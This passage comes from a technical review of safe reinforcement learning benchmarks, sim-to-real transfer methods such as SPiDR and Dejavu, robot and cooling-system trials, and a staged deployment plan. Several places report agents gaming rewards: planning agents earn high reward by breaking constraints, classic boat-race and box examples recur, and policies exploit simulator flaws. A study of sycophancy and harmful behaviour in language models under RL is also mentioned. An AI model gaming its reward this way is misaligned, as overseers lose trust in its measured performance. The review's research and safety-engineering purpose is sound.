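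With warnings, both models avoided every dangerous action in all five text tasks by the last round. The warnings come from the hidden score, though, so someone still has to recognise harm when it happens. The study shows that a capable model can infer a usable rule from a very sparse cost signal, at least in simple tasks where it understands the mechanics.

### Planning problems with known answers

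One advantage of small grids is that researchers can calculate the best policy. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) extends this advantage to much larger problems. Its nine environments come from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, and include power generation, inventory and chemical production. The test cases are deterministic, so an optimisation solver can find the highest reward possible without breaking a constraint.

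They trained five safe reinforcement learning methods and ran each finished policy for 10 episodes. For seven of the tasks, the table compares the solver's answer with the best learned result, chosen with priority to low cost.

| Task | Solver's reward | Best learned reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power network | −268 | −298 | 0 |
| Managing inventory | 11,266 | 7,599 | 0 |
| Maintaining compressors | −1,222 | −1,273 | 20 |
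| Switching generators on and off | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9 |
| Storing energy in batteries | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
| Blending raw materials | 1,800 | about 0 | 190 |
| Scheduling production | 364 | −12 | 71 |

Ramanujam and colleagues count the first four tasks as reasonably solved, since the reward is within 35% of the solver's and the constraint cost is low. In the battery task, the agent was safe but spent about two thirds more than necessary. The agents in the last two tasks failed on both measures, so they hadn't learned the task, rather than giving up reward for safety. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no equipment decisions and constraints linking many time steps make these problems hard. The two-route grid has neither, so success on it would be no evidence that an agent can handle them.

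Comparing agents with the solver also shows when they earned reward by breaking the rules. On the power network, a multiplier version of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, scored −19, far above the best legal score of −268, but its cost was 689,140. On compressor maintenance, P3O beat the solver only slightly, −1,188 to −1,222. That reward alone could be mistaken for slightly better planning, but P3O's cost was 752.

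### Cameras and harder versions of a task

On most grids, the agent receives the positions of the hazards directly, but a robot with a camera also has to recognise them. *HASARD* tests six methods on this problem at three levels of difficulty, using first-person images from a shooter game engine.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tested the effect of camera input by replacing sensor readings with small camera images on the same tasks. Rewards fell, staying within the budget became harder, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned a useful policy, including PPO trained on reward alone. Safe results with sensor readings therefore can't replace a test with a camera.

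Training on an easy version of a task sometimes helps an agent on a harder one. *HASARD* reports gains from training on its levels in order of difficulty. In CRAX, this approach helped a humanoid walk under a low ceiling and a two-legged walker avoid hazards, but it didn't help a robot driving to goals.

Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents on reward alone and added the constraint halfway through. On the hardest arm-reaching task, every safe method except FOCOPS ended over the budget. The agents had evidently learned habits in the first half that most methods couldn't undo in the second. If an engineer plans to add a constraint after a robot has learned its task, it is worth testing whether the method can still meet it.

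### Which findings recur

The failures that recur most clearly come from the reward. The box still ends up in the corner, trained language models go back and forth on the boat race's arrow, and planning agents earn extra reward by breaking constraints. These incentives don't depend on the size of the environment or the type of agent, so researchers who find them on a small grid can reasonably expect them elsewhere. Failures of learning and perception are less predictable. The language models avoided the water that the 2017 agents had entered, but misread a map that those agents had received as plain numbers.

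Rankings of safe methods seem to carry over poorly between benchmarks, though no study appears to have correlated them. *HASARD* reports that the PID multiplier was the most effective method it tested, but in CRAX that method ranked first on only one of 24 task levels, and P3O and FOCOPS were the strongest. In SafeOR-Gym, CRPO and the multiplier version of TRPO did best, and P3O often performed much worse in evaluation than in training. The three benchmarks differ in their methods, tuning and scoring, so this comparison is only suggestive.

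*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests methods that learn from recorded data. Many of them struggled to stay safe on the circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium but could stay safe on the circle tasks in another simulator, Bullet-Safety-Gym. The paper suggests that Safety-Gymnasium's longer episodes and shorter time steps explain the difference. If changing the simulator matters this much for two tasks with the same name, a ranking of methods on a small grid is unlikely to hold for a robot.

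In ordinary reinforcement learning, too, an algorithm that does well in one environment can do poorly in another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that TRPO could do significantly better than other algorithms on a simulated swimmer but quite poorly on HalfCheetah. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) argues that an algorithm that does well on a benchmark should also do well in other environments with similar objectives. There is little evidence that safe reinforcement learning benchmarks meet this standard.

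Predictions about language models can be just as unreliable across environments. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models in three text environments and looked for earlier test scores that predicted harmful behaviour. Model size and general capability correlated with harmful behaviour in all three, although the result for size depended heavily on a single 13B model. Scores for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, robustly predicted it in only one environment.

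A direct study of rankings would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give the same methods equal tuning on two benchmarks and correlate the rankings. They would need more methods than most papers include, because with only eight, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

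## Moving a constrained policy onto a real controller

Engineers usually train a constrained policy in a simulator and then copy it to a physical machine. The machine never behaves exactly as the simulator does, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. A policy that stays within its budget in every simulated test can therefore still exceed that budget on the machine.

### What a physical machine adds

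On the two-route grid, the agent moves one cell at a time, always observes its position, and receives a cost as soon as it enters the lava. Physical controllers rarely have any of these advantages.

A machine keeps moving between commands from its controller. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) trained a drone that flies at up to 1 metre per second and updates its command every 0.03 seconds. It can travel up to 3 cm between commands, and each extra step of delay in the sensors or motors can add another 3 cm before a correction takes effect. Training without that delay does not teach the policy to leave room for it.

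Sensor readings are noisy, and some harms are hard to sense at all. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cost based on joint angles, which the robot measures accurately, to keep a four-legged robot's legs from hitting each other. Such collisions can damage the robot or make it fall. The cost is 1 for every step in which any joint is near the end of its range. A policy that satisfies a constraint on a substitute cost like this one may still sometimes cause the harm the constraint was meant to prevent.

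Machines also change with use as motors weaken and tyres lose grip, so a policy can start to exceed its budget long after passing its tests.

A simulator gets some of the physics wrong. For example, the one that As and colleagues used to train a race car ignores the forces between the tyres and the ground. Training can make such errors more harmful, because the agent searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that is safe only in the simulator.

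### One wrong number on the two-route grid

Suppose the simulator gives the short route a 2% risk of falling, but the real risk is 3%. With a 1% budget, training produces the half-and-half policy, which falls in 1% of simulated trips and 1.5% of real ones. To keep the real risk within 1%, the agent can take the short route at most one time in three, so the designer would have to set the simulated budget to 0.02 / 3, or about 0.67%. The policy's real return would be 41.85, compared with 42.28 for the half-and-half policy and 41 for always taking the long route.

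This correction is easy only because the example gives the real risk. A designer who had to find the error by experiment would need about 2,800 real trips, with about 42 falls, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fall rate was above 1%, using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The damage also depends on how close the policy brings the agent to the hazard. An agent that always takes the long route never goes near the lava, so the error in the slip risk doesn't affect its safety.

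### Why averaging over simulators can understate cost

Domain randomisation is the standard way to train a policy when the simulator is imperfect. The designer picks a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, mass or motor strength, and trains the agent in many simulators with values drawn from those ranges. The agent must learn behaviour that works in all of these simulators.

When a policy is trained across several simulators, the usual constraint requires only that the average cost stay within the budget. Suppose a designer trains on the two-route grid with slip risks of 1%, 2% and 3%, each equally often. The average risk is 2%, so the half-and-half policy meets a 1% budget, but the agent will fall on 1.5% of trips if the real risk is 3%. Requiring the policy to meet the budget in the worst of the three simulators would keep falls within the budget at a real risk of 3%, but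 not at 4%.

The simulated cost can also be too low when all the simulators are identical and there is nothing to average. As and colleagues construct an example in which the simulators share the same small error. One action has a 60% chance in simulation, but a 70% chance in reality, of leading to a state that brings both reward and cost. The other action has a 50% chance in simulation and a 60% chance in reality. If the budget allows at most 60%, training chooses the first action, which breaks the limit in reality. The simulators are off by at most 10 percentage points, and the same construction works for any smaller error.

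Widening the ranges doesn't always help. In a simulated version of the race car, As and colleagues widened the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policy still violated its limit in the test simulator.

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead make the agent robust before it leaves the training environment. Earlier methods could make this transfer safe only if the new environment kept the same safety-related dynamics. Zubia and colleagues prove safety when those dynamics differ, under an assumption they call mild. Judging by the title of an earlier version, *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (2024), they make the agent robust by disturbing its actions during training. On the two-route grid, disturbances that raised the slip risk during training from 2% to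 3% would have the same effect as lowering the budget to 0.67%. This training protects only against changes that the disturbances resemble.

### SPiDR: adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation but makes the agent pay for entering situations where the simulators disagree. It works as follows:

1. Choose ranges for the uncertain physical quantities and draw a set of simulators from them.
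2. Run the policy in each simulator. At every step, also simulate the same action from the same state in several others.
3. Measure how much the predicted next states differ, by adding up the variance of each component, such as position or speed. Call the result v.
4. Replace the cost c with c + w × v, where w is a weight that the designer chooses.
5. Solve the resulting CMDP with any constrained method, such as a multiplier.

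The method rests on a bound on the real cost:

real J_c(π) ≤ average simulated J_c(π) + γL / (1 − γ) × average D

D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change between neighbouring states. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ / (1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at every step can add up to a large cost. If the whole right-hand side is within the budget, the real cost is too.

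Nobody can calculate D without data from the real machine, so SPiDR uses w × v instead. The SPiDR paper proves that disagreement among the simulators can bound the gap if the real machine is close to the simulated range, but the bound has an extra term for errors that the simulators share. If they all leave out the same force, their predictions can match and still be wrong.

The two-route grid shows another limitation. If the lava and the next safe cell are one unit apart, the variance at the dangerous step is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A weight of about 0.51 then raises the short route's cost from 0.02 to 0.03, which is the right correction. But this variance comes from the random slips, and it would be the same if every simulator gave a risk of 2%. In the two-action example, the safer action has the slightly larger variance, 0.25 compared with 0.24. Disagreement between simulators is a more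 useful signal in robotics, where repeating an action in the same simulator usually gives nearly the same result.

### What SPiDR did on two robots

As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 (ten trials). The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions counted more towards its safety limit. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the safety limits in simulation but greatly exceeded them on both real robots, while policies trained with SPiDR stayed within the limits on both.

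The cautious policy SPiDR trained for the Go1 lost about as much reward in the move from simulation to the real robot as one trained with ordinary domain randomisation. The car did better with SPiDR because it drove more slowly and didn't overshoot the goal.

As and colleagues recommend starting with a weight w that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then lowering w on the real machine until the measured cost approaches the budget. The first deployment is safe only if the starting value is large enough, which the designer has to judge. The published results therefore include some tuning on the real robots, although the policies learned only in simulation. SPiDR doesn't check actions at run time, so all the safety came from the learned policy.

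They also tried the simpler correction from the two-route grid, which is to lower the budget in simulation. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 both reduced the cost on the real car but left it over the limit. With a budget of 0, the multiplier method did not find a policy that met the constraint even in training. A lower budget works on the grid because all of the error is in one step, but on the car it penalises safe and uncertain situations alike.

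### Dejavu: testing a candidate on existing data

SPiDR makes a policy more likely to be safe, but it doesn't test a particular policy on a particular machine. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) introduces such a test, called Dejavu. It uses data from a safe policy already in service to estimate a new policy's constraint cost before the new policy controls anything.

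1. Train the candidate in simulation, with a penalty for moving far from the policy in service, and then freeze it.
2. Record real episodes with the policy in service.
3. At each step, divide the candidate's probability of the recorded action by the probability under the policy in service. Multiply these ratios over the episode so far, and weight the cost at that step by the product.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound, U, on the average weighted cost.
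5. Deploy the candidate if U + γ^H × c_max / (1 − γ) ≤ d. Otherwise, collect more data or reject it.

The second term in the test covers any cost after the recording stops at step H. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum cost per step of c_max = 1, this term is only 0.004 for recordings of 1,000 steps but about 37 for recordings of 100. If the task itself ends at step H, the term is zero because there is no later cost.

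An ordinary confidence bound becomes unreliable if an engineer checks it repeatedly and stops at the first good result. Dejavu avoids this with a bound built from imaginary bets that the candidate is within its limit. The bettor's capital starts at 1, grows when the weighted cost is low and shrinks when it is high. With a 5% error level, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 20, and an unsafe candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. To cover an unlimited series of tests, Dejavu divides a fixed total error among them.

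On the two-route grid, suppose the policy in service takes the short route on 10% of trips and the real slip risk there is 3%, so it falls on 0.3% of trips. The table shows the results the test would give for three candidates with a budget of 0.01, a 5% error level and no limit on the weights. The last column comes from Tangri and Calliess's lower bound on the data required.

| Candidate's use of the short route | Weight of each recorded fall | Expected cost | Average trips needed to pass |
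|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.006 | at least 4,500 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.009 | at least 161,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.015 | over budget |

The calculation doesn't use the simulated slip risk, so a bad simulator can't make the test unsafe. It can only produce candidates that fail the test or need a lot of data. A candidate whose slip risk is close to the budget needs far more data than one with some slack.

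### Dejavu's assumptions and data needs

Dejavu requires a safe starting policy, bounded costs and candidate policies that weren't trained on the data used to test them. It also assumes independent episodes and a machine that doesn't change, so wear can invalidate an old result. The policy in service must have some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. Many industrial controllers always take the same action in the same situation, so their records can't support this test unless someone adds a little randomness.

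The weights also have to stay below a known maximum. Dejavu reduces larger weights to that maximum, which lowers the estimated cost. In the experiments, the maximum was about 2.72. With that limit on the grid, each fall would count as 2.72 instead of 5 for the 50% candidate, and its estimated cost would be 0.008. With enough data, the test would approve this candidate even though it falls too often.

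Engineers can detect this problem from the retained weight, which is the average weight after the cut-off. It equals 1 if the cut-off removes nothing, and for the 50% candidate it would be 0.77. Tangri and Calliess report it for their three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | How the "production" version differs from training | Production steps used per run | Retained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot with a speed limit | motors 10–30% stronger, up to 10% less mass, less damping | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
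| Robot driving to goals among hazards | similar changes, plus a delay of one step | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake, based on FrozenLake | moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

All three benchmarks simulate the production environment too, so Dejavu has no physical results yet. The retained weight was below 1 on each benchmark, so the formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover these runs. Even so, separate evaluations of the deployed policies found that no more than the allowed 10% were unsafe over 20 runs per benchmark. SPiDR also stayed safe but earned less reward, and its weight needed tuning for each production environment.

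Collecting 9.57 million steps of data on a physical machine takes about 53 hours of continuous operation at 50 actions a second. That is manageable for a fleet of warehouse robots or a machine that runs all day, but difficult for a single research robot that needs someone to reset it.

### A drone in two simulators and in a room

In a drone study published in October 2026, Tan and colleagues measured the gap in two stages. They trained a policy to fly to a target around cylindrical obstacles, using a multiplier and a constraint that emphasises the worst moment of a flight instead of the total cost. In 10,240 simulated scenarios, the policy reached every target and entered an obstacle in 0.44% of flights. With the multiplier fixed at 4, nearly every flight entered an obstacle, and with it fixed at 32, only 19% of flights reached the target.

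Tan and colleagues then moved the policy, without retraining it, to Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with the PX4 flight controller in the loop. Over 100 flights, the average deepest incursion into an obstacle rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. They attribute the increase to noise and to differences in how the flight controller responds.

The physical drone repeated a tenth of these test cases, ten flights in all, without any incursion. That result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. On a separate course with four obstacles and a narrowest gap of about 1 metre, the drone reached all 12 waypoints but cut into an obstacle by up to 8 cm on one leg. The worst flight in Gazebo was a much better guide to this incursion than the average.

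These tests were also easier than ordinary indoor flight. The policy received the exact layout of virtual obstacles, with physical objects standing in for them, and a motion-capture system tracked the drone. The simulation measured clearance from the drone's centre of mass, so a rotor could still touch an obstacle in a flight with no incursion. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles during training, and the added margin should include the drone's own size. The policy's safety came from training with the learned multiplier, since no separate filter corrected its actions.

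### Legged robots

Training can teach a legged robot to respect its motor limits, but the form of the constraint matters. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, trained a Unitree Go2 to cross rough ground while limiting quantities such as joint torque and speed. When the robot exceeds a limit, their method scales down the reward for that step and for everything after it, as if the episode had some chance of ending there. Larger violations lose more reward. They compared this with other ways of handling the limits:

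| Treatment of the limits in training | Violation rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| Constraint that scales down present and future reward | 0.50% |
| Fixed penalty for each violation | 1.9% |
| Conventional reward with many hand-tuned terms | 13.3% |
| No limits | 53.4% |

The violation rate is the share of time steps over the limit for the worst combination of limit and joint. Without limits, the agent learned to exploit the simulator with movements that a real robot couldn't perform safely. The comparison with fixed penalties is less certain, because it used only three seeds and three penalty sizes, one of which produced a stable gait. The constrained policy worked on a physical Go2 without retraining, but the violation rates all come from simulation.

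A learned policy may break its limits far more often on hardware than in simulation. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports that a policy running without a filter had 3.14 violations a second in simulation and 10.04 on the real robot, mostly of torque limits. Adding an optimisation-based action filter removed every violation in simulation and all but some joint-speed violations on the robot.

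*Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses an optimiser to enforce hard and soft limits on a six-legged robot's movements. The robot crossed snowy slopes and stairs outdoors. Its safety depended on both a learned policy and a model-based controller, so the trial provides little evidence of how the policy would behave alone.

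Learning directly on the machine is still harder. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the reward weights while a real four-legged robot learns to walk. According to the paper, no method yet guarantees near-zero violations during learning. An earlier six-legged robot learned to walk within 20 minutes without falling, but much of this was due to the stability of its extra legs.

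### Buildings and data centres

Cooling systems change slowly and already have working controllers, which makes a fallback easy to provide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials from 2022 in two commercial buildings. The agent chose target values for the existing controllers and switched equipment on and off. When it had no safe action, it handed control back to the building's usual rules, a safeguard separate from the learned policy.

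*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) compared two heat pump controllers in a house, one learned and one that plans using a model of the building. The learned controller saved 20.9% of the heat pump's energy and the planner saved 18.1%, but the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that the learned controller would take a third less engineering work in another house. The learned controller's main difficulties were starting safely and coping with differences between the modelled and the real house, so the trial is better evidence of savings than of safety.

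*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a controller that imitated existing behaviour before learning and then had its unsafe actions corrected. This reduced temperature violations far more than reward shaping did. The review also concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. A system by Zhan and colleagues is a recent exception. It learned from recorded data and saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), but the savings alone don't show what kept the temperatures safe.

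### A deployment sequence

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes moving from simulation to hardware tests, then to a "shadow mode" and finally to limited control. The sequence below adds the checks that the robot studies suggest. An engineer should set the numbers for each stage's stopping conditions before that stage begins.

| Stage | What to do | Stop or go back if |
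|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the cost | Check that the machine's own sensors detect the harm | known harmful events don't register as a cost |
| 2. Train | Randomise the simulator, include delay and noise, and leave a margin below the budget | the policy exceeds its budget at any plausible setting |
| 3. Change simulator | Run the frozen policy in a more detailed simulator | the worst result uses up the safety margin |
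| 4. Add a safeguard | Install a filter or fallback controller and send it unsafe commands on purpose | one unsafe command gets through |
| 5. Test the hardware | Connect the real control computer to a simulated machine | delays exceed those used in training |
| 6. Run in shadow mode | Log the policy's choices while the existing controller stays in charge | it proposes unsafe actions, or Dejavu's test rejects it |
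| 7. Give limited control | Use low speeds or non-critical equipment, with a person supervising | any hard limit breaks, or the upper bound on average cost is still over budget when the planned trials end |
| 8. Expand gradually | Keep recording costs and every intervention by the safeguard | costs or interventions rise |

Shadow mode shows how the policy responds to situations that the existing controller creates, but not where the policy's own actions would lead. A cooling policy may look sensible at every logged moment and still let a room warm up slowly once it controls the cooling. Limited control is the first stage that can reveal this problem.

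The safeguard can also hide a bad policy. If a filter corrects a tenth of all actions, the machine may have no violations while depending entirely on the filter's model for safety. The engineer should therefore count interventions separately from violations and send the policy back to training if the filter intervenes often.

After a repair, a software update or noticeable wear, the engineer should return to stage 6, because the earlier measurements no longer apply to the machine.
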